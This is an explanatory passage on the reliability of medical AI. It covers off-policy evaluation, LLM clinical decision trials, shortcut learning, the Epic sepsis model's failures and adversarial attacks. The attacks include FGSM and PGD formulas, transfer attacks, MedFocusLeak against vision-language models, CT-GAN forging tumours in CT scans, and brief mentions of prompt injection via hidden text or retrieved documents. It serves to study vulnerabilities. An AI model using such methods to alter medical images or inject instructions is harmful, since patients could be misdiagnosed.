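The difficulty is to estimate how many patients would have survived under a policy that nobody followed. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* explains the usual solution, off-policy evaluation, which uses patients treated in one way to estimate the results of treating them in another. One common version gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy advises. For each patient *i*, the weight is a product over all the four-hour steps *t*:

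*wᵢ* = ∏ *π(aₜ | sₜ)* / *μ(aₜ | sₜ)*

Here *π* is the probability that the new policy would choose the dose the patient received, and *μ* is the probability that doctors would choose it for such a patient. If *Gᵢ* is the patient's total reward, the estimated value of the policy is the weighted average:

*V* = Σ *wᵢGᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

If the policy picks a single dose at each step, *π* is 1 when the doctor gave that dose and 0 otherwise, so one departure reduces the patient's weight to zero. Suppose doctors choose the advised dose 80% of the time, which is a generous assumption when there are 25 options. Over 72 hours, or 18 steps, about 1.8% of patients (0.8¹⁸), or 180 out of 10,000, would receive the advised dose every time and keep a nonzero weight.

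Those 180 patients do not count equally. Suppose five of them at one point received a dose that doctors give to only 2% of similar patients. Dividing by 0.02 instead of 0.8 makes each of their weights 40 times as large, so the five together outweigh the other 175. A standard formula for the effective sample size, (Σ *w*)² / Σ *w*², gives about 17. The estimate from 10,000 records is then roughly as reliable as one from 17 patients, and it could change completely if two or three of the five had died instead of survived. Researchers often let the policy choose other doses with a small probability so that no weight is exactly zero, but most records still have almost no weight. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) warned of this problem in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. It is worst for policies that differ a lot from what doctors already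 do, which are also the policies that would be most useful.

A larger database would help with the sample size but would not remove confounding. The formula is valid only if the state includes everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the patient's chances. If a doctor gave more vasopressor because the patient looked grey and clammy, and nobody recorded the patient's appearance, the deaths of such patients will make the drug look more harmful than it is.

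The same objection applies to a simpler argument that researchers often make, that a program's advice is good because patients whose treatment was close to it died least often. *Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Critical Care Medicine*, an editorial, cites a sepsis study by Su and colleagues in which mortality was lowest among patients who received close to the volume of fluid that the program recommended. Komorowski and colleagues reported a similar pattern. But doctors give extreme doses mainly to the sickest patients, so almost any policy that recommends moderate doses would produce this pattern.

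Later work has improved the method without closing this gap. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four kinds of hazardous decision in sepsis care. The AI Clinician made three of the four less often than doctors did, and the team reduced hazardous decisions further by changing the reward. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, built a reward that also reflects the indicators in existing treatment guidelines, because it is hard to tell from a patient's survival or death which dose was responsible. *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy* reports lower estimated mortality for its policy than for the doctors' own. According to the paper, the policy needs validation on data from elsewhere before anyone tries it at the bedside.

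*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) presents a rule for when to start vasopressin, a drug that doctors often add when the usual vasopressor is not enough. The rule was derived from 3,608 patients and tested on the records of more than 10,000 others. It would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, whereas doctors had done so in 31%. Patients whose treatment matched the rule had lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). This is better evidence than the AI Clinician had, because the result is precise and comes from patients at other hospitals. However, the study compared patients whose doctors chose to treat them differently, so only a randomised trial can show whether following the rule saves lives.

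### Language models that read the record

Watson and the AI Clinician both needed the patient's condition in a fixed form. An earlier Watson project at MD Anderson, a cancer hospital in Houston, cost more than $60 million and failed because it could not turn medical records into that form. The project's leader told STAT that her team had spent countless hours on the acronyms, shorthand and mistakes in doctors' notes. LLMs handle such text far better, which is the main reason developers now use them for treatment advice.

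The report began with a 66-year-old woman who has lung cancer and weak kidneys. When her oncologist asks for a treatment plan, the software first selects material from her health record, because the whole record may not fit into the model's input or may contain so much that the model misses the important parts. If the software leaves out the kidney test, the model can't take her weak kidneys into account.

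Next, the software looks for relevant guidelines, a step called retrieval. The developers have cut the guidelines into passages and used another model to convert each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. The software converts the question in the same way and picks the passages with the closest numbers, perhaps five or ten. These may include the recommended drug but miss a paragraph on kidney disease that appears twenty pages later.

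The software then completes the prompt by adding the oncologist's question and the format for the model's answer. In some systems, the model can output a request for more information, such as another laboratory value or a web search, and the software adds the result to the prompt before the model continues.

The software turns the answer into a draft order by extracting the drug, dose and schedule and matching them to entries in the hospital's drug catalogue. Ordinary programs with fixed rules can then check for allergies and interactions. A clinician normally has to sign the order, although in a pilot in Utah an AI system renews some prescriptions itself.

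Memorial Sloan Kettering's lead trainer complained that treatment guidelines for advanced lung cancer had changed within a week and that Watson could not keep up. Retrieval makes updating much easier because somebody only has to replace a document, but the model can still misread or ignore a passage. In *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making in oncology*, Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 access to about 6,800 medical documents, image-analysis tools and web search, and tested it on 20 invented patients. Its answers covered 87.2% of the expected points with these additions and 30.3% without them. It cited guidelines correctly 75.5% of the time, so a doctor would still need to check its citations.

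### Trials of LLM advice

The largest test on real patients took place at 15 primary care clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult, a tool that the clinic company Penda Health built on an OpenAI model. The tool checked the notes during the visit and showed green, yellow or red depending on how serious a problem it found. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of 5,666 visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

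Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in how they reported feeling afterwards. The reviewers saw only what the clinicians had written down, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI staff co-wrote the study. Even so, it is better evidence than any of the Watson research of what happens when working clinicians use such software, because it compared clinicians who had the tool with others who did not.

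Randomised trials with invented cases allow better control. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 92 doctors to manage five cases using their usual resources, either with or without GPT-4. The GPT-4 group scored 6.5 percentage points higher on an expert-designed scale and spent about two minutes longer on each case. GPT-4 alone scored about as well as the doctors who used it.

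Google's AMIE is closer to the retrieval design, since it consults clinical guidelines while planning treatment. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin et al., 2025) compared it with 21 primary care doctors on 100 cases, each spread over several visits, with actors as the patients. Specialists who did not know which plans came from AMIE rated its management reasoning as no worse than the doctors' and its treatments as more precise. The consultations took place by text chat, which is unfamiliar to most doctors.

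LLMs do less well when the user is not a doctor. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked them what to do, such as see a GP or call an ambulance. Those who used an LLM chose correctly less than 45% of the time, no better than those who used any source they liked. The models did better alone when given the full scenario, which suggests that much of the problem was what people told the models and how they used the replies.

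The models in these trials are old, and newer ones would probably score higher on the invented cases. But higher scores would not show that patients live longer or have fewer complications, and none of these trials showed that either.

### What an outsider could influence

Watson's ranking of treatments depended on the attributes staff entered and on its trainers' preferences. A false pathology report could have changed the recommendation only if someone entered the false finding into one of the fields. A misleading journal article could have appeared among the supporting evidence without changing the ranking.

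The AI Clinician takes measurements and past doses as input, but no free text. To change its advice, an attacker would have to falsify a laboratory result or monitor reading enough to move the patient into another of the 750 groups, or corrupt the records used to train the program. Falsifying measurements requires access to hospital systems or equipment, and staff may notice a blood pressure that does not fit the patient's condition.

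The prompt of an LLM with retrieval can include much more outside material, such as referral letters, documents the patient brings, patient portal messages and web pages. An outsider can therefore change the facts it is given, as with Watson, and can also attempt prompt injection.

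## Errors without an attacker: new scanners, hospitals and unusual patients

A model can also go wrong when nobody has tampered with its input. In the earlier example, mammography software screened 10,000 women, found 54 of the 60 cancers and raised 696 false alarms. Suppose a second screening programme uses the same software and threshold for another 10,000 women, 60 of them with cancer, but here the software's sensitivity is 80% and its specificity 85%. It finds 48 cancers, misses 12 and flags about 1,491 women who do not have cancer. One in 32 of the women it flags has cancer, compared with one in 14 before.

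False alarms and missed cancers both became more common, so the software is worse at distinguishing women with cancer from women without it. Adjusting the threshold would not restore the original performance, because it reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. If the new mammograms had only shifted all the scores up or down, one kind of error would have become rarer and the other more common, and a new threshold could have corrected the shift. The screening programme would notice the false alarms within weeks, but cancers that human readers also missed might not be discovered for years.

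### What changes from one hospital to another

Two machines can take X-rays of the same breast that look alike to a radiologist but contain different brightness values. Manufacturers process the raw signal differently, and hospitals use different display settings and levels of file compression. Preprocessing removes only the differences that developers anticipated. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes an unexpected difference at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The emergency department and the wards used portable X-ray machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours, so air appeared white instead of black. A network had learned to tell the two departments' images apart without error, and the researchers noticed the inversion only when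 they looked through the images by hand.

Results also depend on the patients. Dense breast tissue, which is more common in younger women, hides tumours on a mammogram, so a programme with many younger women would probably have lower sensitivity on any machine. Even if the software works equally well everywhere, a flagged woman is less likely to have cancer where the disease is rarer. With 30 cancers among the 10,000 women instead of 60, and the original sensitivity and specificity, only one in 27 flagged women would have cancer.

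A single hospital can also change over time. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a model to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays from one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on patients from February 2020 to February 2021, but 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution, with data up to January 2022. The virus, the vaccines and the reasons for taking an X-ray all changed during that time. But the two periods overlap, so the drop may also reflect how the team assembled the two sets.

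### Learning the hospital instead of the disease

A network may learn to recognise something that merely accompanies the disease, a problem researchers call shortcut learning. Zech and colleagues studied it with 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of X-rays labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

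A model trained to detect pneumonia on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Most of that drop arose because the 0.931 overstated how well the model detected pneumonia. On new images from Mount Sinai alone the AUC was 0.805, and on those from NIH alone it was 0.733. The pooled figure was higher because it included many comparisons between a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it, and the model could get those right by recognising the hospital. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient had an AUC of 0.861.

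Another network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from both places. One clue was a metal token that technicians put in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but the network could also identify the hospital from most other parts of the image.

To find out whether pneumonia models exploit such clues, the team built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each place, and changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between them:

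| Pneumonia rate in training (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUC at the same two places | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly an X-ray's source hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model did at the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it did in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia. Models trained at a single site did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at that site, so using a model at a new hospital does not always make it perform worse.

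Testing a model at another hospital will not expose a shortcut that also works there. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, which is much easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse itself. Zech and colleagues point out that a model might learn to detect the tube instead. It could then pass tests at any number of hospitals and still miss collapsed lungs in emergency department patients who don't have a tube yet.

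### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure of this kind involved health records rather than images. In 2018 the American health record software company Epic released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*), yet it raised alerts for nearly a fifth of all hospitalised patients (MedCity News, 2021).

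Epic disputed the study, partly over what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but he considered the billing codes Epic had used to identify sepsis too imprecise to be useful to doctors.

The pandemic then changed which patients hospitals treated. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, and daily alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused its alerts after nurses complained. The study did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled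 routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the original model also performed poorly because it used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so this input, like the chest tube, improves the model's score on old records but gives the doctor little new information. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested the original version in two county emergency departments in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* and found a median warning time of zero minutes.

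Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. Wong, Currey and their co-authors tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had retrained it. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, up from 0.65 to 0.84 for the original version at the same sites. The sites still differed a great deal. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have needed an alert threshold of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta one of 37. Michigan would have caught far fewer cases with Emory's threshold. Between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged at these thresholds had sepsis. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the old one.

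### Unusual but real anatomy

Developers train vision-language models on far more varied images than a single hospital could supply, which should make the models less dependent on one hospital's practices. But nearly all of those images show standard anatomy. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) collected 100 images of rare anatomy, such as extra fingers, a heart pointing to the right, or two kidneys fused into one. They matched these with 100 images of ordinary anatomy and asked 25 models and three medical students simple questions, such as how many kidneys a scan shows.

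| | Ordinary anatomy | Rare anatomy |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.1% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% |
| MedGemma 4B (a medical model) | 69.9% | 33.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81.1% | 26.0% |
| Average of all 25 models | 71% | 28% |

Many of the wrong answers described normal anatomy. When the kidneys were fused, the models counted two separate ones in 96% of cases. Larger models did not do much better. In one family, the smallest model scored 25.0% on rare anatomy and the largest, with over 100 times as many weights, scored 25.9%. Giving the models more time to reason made no consistent difference. Warning them that the image might show something rare raised most models' scores by 4 to 14 percentage points, but a large gap remained. When the researchers instead led the models to expect unusual anatomy, the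 models began to fail on ordinary images. This suggests that the answers depended more on expectations about the anatomy than on the image itself.

Counting kidneys is a different task from diagnosis, and Mayer and colleagues say they have not shown worse care for patients with rare anatomy. In a small follow-up on clinical decisions, three models did better on the rare cases than on the ordinary ones, but apparently because they chose the more cautious option whatever the image showed. All of the models in the table date from 2025. Newer ones may do better, but this would need testing, because the earlier gains in size and reasoning had so little effect.

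### Several small image changes at once

An image passes through several steps between the scanner and the model, and each can alter it slightly. *CoDA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) imitated three such changes: uneven brightness from the scanner, shifts in contrast and tone when software prepares the image for display, and loss of detail from resizing and compression. A search program tried different settings and combinations, and kept the version of each image that most worsened the model's answer. To keep the images plausible, each version had to score above a minimum for structural similarity to the original, where 1 means identical.

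The team tested four medical models that convert an image and short descriptions of "disease" and "no disease" into numbers and pick the description closer to the image. Developers also use such models as the visual part of larger assistants. For each type of scan there were 100 images with disease and 100 without, so guessing would score 50%. These are the accuracies before and after the changes, with the similarity limit at 0.8:

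| Model | Brain MRI | Chest X-ray | Abdominal CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMed-CLIP | 81.5% → 44.0% | 64.0% → 24.5% | 57.5% → 22.0% |
| UniMed-CLIP | 65.0% → 44.0% | 58.5% → 42.5% | 54.0% → 8.5% |
| BMC-CLIP | 78.5% → 57.0% | 50.5% → 32.5% | 54.0% → 40.0% |
| Rad-CLIP | 93.0% → 50.5% | 85.5% → 28.0% | 50.0% → 30.0% |

The CT results mean little, because the models were barely better than guessing to begin with. Rad-CLIP's results on MRI and X-ray are more worrying, because it started out accurate. Even with a stricter similarity limit of 0.9, its accuracy on X-rays fell to 33.5%.

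Chen and colleagues conclude that chains of changes do more damage than any single step. For instance, Rad-CLIP's accuracy on X-rays fell to 40.0% with display changes alone and to 28.0% with the full search. But this comparison is biased toward their conclusion, because the full search chose the worst of seven options for each image, including the single steps.

The search also had access to the correct answer and the model's scores, so it partly resembles a deliberate attack. Real scanner settings are not chosen to cause as many errors as possible, and ordinary variation would rarely push accuracy far below 50%. CoDA therefore estimates how much plausible changes could reduce accuracy, but it doesn't estimate how often such changes would occur in a hospital.

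### What an average hides

Horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys are joined at the bottom, affects about one person in 500, so a test set of 1,000 ordinary abdominal scans would contain about two cases. Getting both wrong would lower a model's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which nobody reading the result would notice.

An overall figure can hide poor results for larger groups too. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new Epic model, without local retraining, on 31,951 hospitalisations near Boston. The model caught 62% of the 1,049 sepsis cases, but only 19 of the 54 cases (35%) in patients under 34. If it had missed all 54, the overall figure would still have been 60%.

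The AUC did not reveal this problem. At 0.87, it was slightly higher for the youngest patients than for all patients together, so the model ranked young patients well against each other. But their scores were generally low, and few of those with sepsis reached the threshold of 25 used for all ages. A lower threshold for young patients might solve much of this, provided that somebody analyses their results separately. The 35% is uncertain because it is based on only 54 cases, a common difficulty with small groups.

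Including many easy cases can also make a model's average performance look better. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) found an AUC of 0.89 for a locally trained version of the new model across 198,494 hospital visits. Two-thirds of these were visits by emergency patients who went home again, and hardly any of those patients had sepsis. Among patients whom the emergency department admitted to hospital, the AUC was 0.75. It is easier to tell a sick group from a healthy one than to find the sickest people within a group, and Zech and colleagues found the same effect when they pooled data from Mount Sinai and NIH.

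Measured performance also depends on the unit of counting. The Epic model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When Tuttle and colleagues evaluated it once per hospital stay, they obtained an AUC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one. When they evaluated its predictions hour by hour, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

### Why confidence is a poor warning

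A model can be confident about a scan unlike those it was trained on. A typical classifier adds up the evidence from the patterns in the image into a number *z* and converts it into a score with the formula 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)). This calculation doesn't measure whether the image resembles the training images, so an unfamiliar scan can produce a large *z* by accident and get a score close to 1.

Even on familiar-looking scans, a model's probabilities can be accurate at one hospital and badly wrong at another. Suppose a model trained at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, gives an image a probability of 75%. The image has raised the odds of pneumonia from 0.52 to 1 to 3 to 1, a factor of about 5.8. At NIH, where the rate was 1.2%, the odds start at 0.012 to 1. The same evidence raises them to 0.07 to 1, a probability of about 7%, but the model would still report 75%.

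Zech and colleagues observed errors of this kind. For a well-calibrated model, a plot of actual pneumonia rates against predicted ones has a slope of 1. The slope was 0.047 when they applied the Mount Sinai model to NIH patients and 10.4 when they applied the NIH model to Mount Sinai patients. The Epic score, like the mammography scores, is not a probability. According to Dutta and colleagues, a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis.

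Vision-language models can answer that they are unsure, but they seldom do so when it would help. When Mayer and colleagues repeated their test with "Unsure" as a permitted answer, leading models chose it on average for 3.1% of the ordinary images and 2.5% of the rare ones, although they were wrong far more often on the rare ones. Chen and colleagues asked models from the GPT and Gemini families to judge whether an image was technically authentic, state their confidence and reconsider after a challenge. The models did fairly well on unaltered images but made persistent high-confidence errors on altered ones. The alterations were meant to look plausible, so some misses are understandable, but a hospital could not have used the models' stated confidence to decide which images needed a second look.

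## How altered images mislead a model or a radiologist

An attacker can make software misread a scan by changing the brightness of its pixels too slightly for anyone to notice. A radiologist can still see the tumour, but the model's score drops. The attacker can also change what the scan shows, for example by replacing the tumour with healthy-looking tissue. The radiologist and the software may then both miss the tumour, and each will appear to confirm the other's reading.

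### Changes too small to see

When developers train a network, they calculate how to adjust its weights so that its error shrinks. An attacker can leave the weights alone and use the same kind of calculation to adjust the image so that the error grows. The simplest version, which dates from 2014, is the fast gradient sign method:

*x′* = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ *L*(*θ*, *x*, *y*))

- *x* is the original image, as a list of brightness values, and *x′* is the altered image.
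- *y* is the correct answer, such as "cancer", and *θ* stands for the network's weights.
- *L* is the loss, which measures how far the network's output is from the correct answer.
- ∇ₓ *L* is the gradient. It has one number for each pixel, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. If the number is negative, darkening the pixel would raise the loss.
- The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1.
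- *ε* is the perturbation budget, in this case the largest change allowed in any one pixel.

Every pixel therefore changes by the same small amount, in whichever direction makes the answer worse.

A linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, shows why this works. Take an image of 224 × 224 pixels, or 50,176 in all, with brightness running from 0 for black to 1 for white. The total is a raw score *z*, which the usual formula, 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)), converts into a probability of cancer. Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.01, ignoring their signs, and the attacker may change each pixel by 0.01. That is two or three of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary digital picture. Changing one pixel moves the raw score by only about 0.0001, but the attacker chooses the direction for every pixel, so all the changes add up:

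*ε* Σ |*wᵢ*| = 0.01 × 50,176 × 0.01 ≈ 5.0

If the raw score was +2, which means an 88% probability of cancer, it is now about −3, or 5%.

Random noise of the same size would barely change the score, because roughly half of the changes would raise it and half would lower it. If all the weights have a magnitude of 0.01, random changes typically move the score by about 0.02, less than a two-hundredth of the change the attacker achieves.

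Changing a single pixel tends to reduce a model's accuracy only slightly. *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis* cites a study by Paul and colleagues in which changing one pixel reduced a model's accuracy on lung screening images by 2–3%, while the fast gradient sign method reduced it by 36%.

Real networks are not linear, but researchers generally trace adversarial examples to the parts of a network that behave almost as if they were. The gradient then plays the role of the weights. It is accurate only close to the image for which the attacker calculated it, so a single large step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

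*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + *α* · sign(∇ₓ *L*(*θ*, *x*ₜ, *y*)))

Here *x*ₜ is the image after *t* steps and *α* is the size of a step. If a pixel has moved further than *ε* from its original value, the projection Π returns it to that limit. Without the projection, many small steps could add up to a visible change. PGD is the most common way to search for adversarial examples when the limit applies to each pixel, according to *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*.

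Some published attacks are visible. *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis* describes an attack by Yılmaz and colleagues that reduced accuracy on mammograms by up to 30%. But the structural similarity between the altered and original images fell below 0.2 out of 1, so a radiologist would almost certainly have noticed something wrong.

### Attacking a model without its weights

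Both formulas require the model's weights, which a vendor normally keeps secret. But an attack that works on a substitute model often works on the real one too, because models trained for similar tasks rely on similar patterns. Researchers say such an attack "transfers".

The linear example shows how similar the substitute must be to the real model. Suppose all the weights have the same size, and the substitute's weights have the same sign as the real model's for 75% of the pixels. Three-quarters of the changes then lower the real score and one-quarter raise it, so the score falls by about 2.5, half as much as before. That still takes it from +2 to −0.5, a probability of 38%. If the signs agreed for only half of the pixels, the changes would cancel out and the attack would be no better than noise.

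Finlayson and colleagues tried both approaches in 2018 on three models they had built to resemble the leading systems of the time. The models looked for eye damage from diabetes in photographs of the retina, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and melanoma in close-up photographs of the skin. For the attacks without access to the weights, the substitute was a separately trained network with the same architecture. The team also tested visible patches, which cover part of the image like a sticker. These are the models' accuracies:

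| | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible changes, using the model's weights | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible changes, using a substitute | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Visible patch, using a substitute | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Visible patch taken from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The models had only two possible answers, so an accuracy of 0% means that the attack reversed every answer. Their average confidence was still 100% when the attacker had the weights and above 90% when the attacker used a substitute model.

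The attacker in the transfer tests knew the target model's architecture, so the results probably overstate how well these attacks would work without that knowledge. Even so, the skin model classified more than a third of the altered images correctly. The patches transferred better than the invisible changes, and the same patch works on any image. An attacker could therefore put one in front of the camera before someone takes the picture. Anyone who looked at the picture would see the patch, but comparing the file with the original would not reveal any tampering, because the original would contain the patch too.

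*Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), published in *Science*, argued that medical AI is vulnerable to attack. Cosmos' *Researchers warn medical AI is vulnerable to attack* describes their main illustration, an image of a harmless mole that a model classified as malignant with 100% confidence after they added invisible noise.

A radiologist or dermatologist may catch an invisible attack fairly easily because, as Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) point out in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, the model's wrong answer will not match what the expert can plainly see. This is convincing for a large tumour, but less so for a doubtful mole, about which specialists disagree anyway, and Finlayson and colleagues expected attackers to choose such cases. The expert also has to look at the image to notice the mismatch.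 In a screening programme where no human reads the lowest-scoring mammograms, an invisible change could lower a mammogram's score enough that nobody would look at it.

### Attacks on vision-language models

A vision-language model returns a description instead of a score, so an attacker has to make it write something false that a doctor would believe. *When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called MedFocusLeak that does this without access to the target model. It alters only the background of the scan, leaving the part that matters for the diagnosis untouched. The changes make the model's numerical representation of the background resemble that of a false finding. They also draw the model's attention, the weight it gives to each part of the image, away from the diseased area. The team calculated the changes using four freely available image models,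 then tested the altered images on six other models.

The test used 1,000 images of six types. Another language model, from the GPT-4 family, compared each model's descriptions of the original and altered images and gave a score from 0 to 1. Scores of 0.7 and above meant the attack had changed an important diagnostic detail while keeping the description plausible. Scores from 0.4 to 0.6 meant a minor or ambiguous change.

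| | InternVL | Qwen2.5-VL | BioMedLlama-Vision | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | MedVLM-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| CT | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| MRI | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Mammogram | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Ultrasound | 0.77 | 0.74 | – | – | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Skin | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

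The paper labels the two missing ultrasound results "predicted", so they are apparently estimates rather than measurements.

Some of the errors would be dangerous, as when a model's description of a brain MRI changed from a possible tumour to a normal scan. Medical training did not reliably protect models from errors, since BioMedLlama-Vision had both the highest and the lowest scores in the table.

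These figures are average scores, not the share of wrong diagnoses. An average of 0.49 for GPT-5 could mean that about half of the attacks succeeded completely, or that most changed something minor. Four older attacks scored between 0.31 and 0.43 on GPT-5, so the new method did modestly better. Two descriptions of the same scan can also differ without any attack, and repeating the test with harmless noise would show how much of the score comes from such differences.

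Ghosh and colleagues also ran a simpler test, in which the models classified 100 chest X-rays and any wrong class counted as a successful attack. BioMedLlama-Vision was wrong more than 90% of the time. This result is easier to interpret, but the rate would overstate the attack's effect if it included images that the model already misread when they were unaltered.

Three medical interns rated the quality of the altered images at 3.5 out of 5 on average, where 5 meant indistinguishable from the original and 3 meant noticeably changed but still readable. This rating does not fully support the paper's claim that the changes are imperceptible. The budget was 16/255, or about 0.06 on the scale from 0 to 1, which is six times the budget in the linear example. With a quarter of that budget, the images looked more like the originals, but the score fell from 0.74 to 0.43 on Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.48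 to 0.33 on Gemini. An attacker who has to get past a careful radiologist would therefore have less success than the table suggests.

Transfer was also fragile. When the team left out one of its four substitute models, the score on Gemini fell to between 0.04 and 0.31, depending on which one was missing. Adding random noise to the altered images, or running them through a program designed to clean them, weakened the attack but did not stop it.

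Ghosh and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason step by step, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and MedVLM-R1, resist such attacks better. The reason may instead be that these models process images less like the substitute models do. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so these results don't show how newer ones would do.

An attacker can also mislead a vision-language model by hiding words in an image, a form of prompt injection that may not require any of this mathematics.

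### Adding and removing tumours

Mirsky and colleagues' CT-GAN (2019) is the best-known demonstration that forged scans can mislead doctors as well as software. It uses generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network, the generator, produces images and another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. Developers train the two against each other, and each round makes the generator's images harder to recognise as fakes.

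Mirsky and colleagues trained two GANs to fill in a missing block of lung tissue. One learned only from examples with large nodules, so it filled the gap with a nodule. The other learned only from examples with tiny, harmless spots, so it filled the gap with tissue that looked healthy. Both used the surrounding tissue as context, so the new part could join up with nearby airways and vessels. The training scans came from a free public collection.

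Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, then read 80 lung scans without knowing the purpose of the study. The team had added cancer to 30 scans, removed it from 30 and left 20 unaltered. On the unaltered scans, the radiologists missed one cancer in 30 readings and raised no false alarms. But they diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of the scans with added cancer. They thought a third of these patients needed surgery or a biopsy immediately and all of them needed some follow-up. In the scans with cancer removed, they found none in 81 of 90 readings, or 90%, although the paper's introduction gives 94%.

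None of the radiologists suspected a forgery, though one mentioned some noise near the site of a removed tumour. A lung cancer model that had won a $1 million competition did no better than the radiologists. It found cancer in all 30 scans with added nodules and found none in 26 of the 30 scans from which the team had removed cancer.

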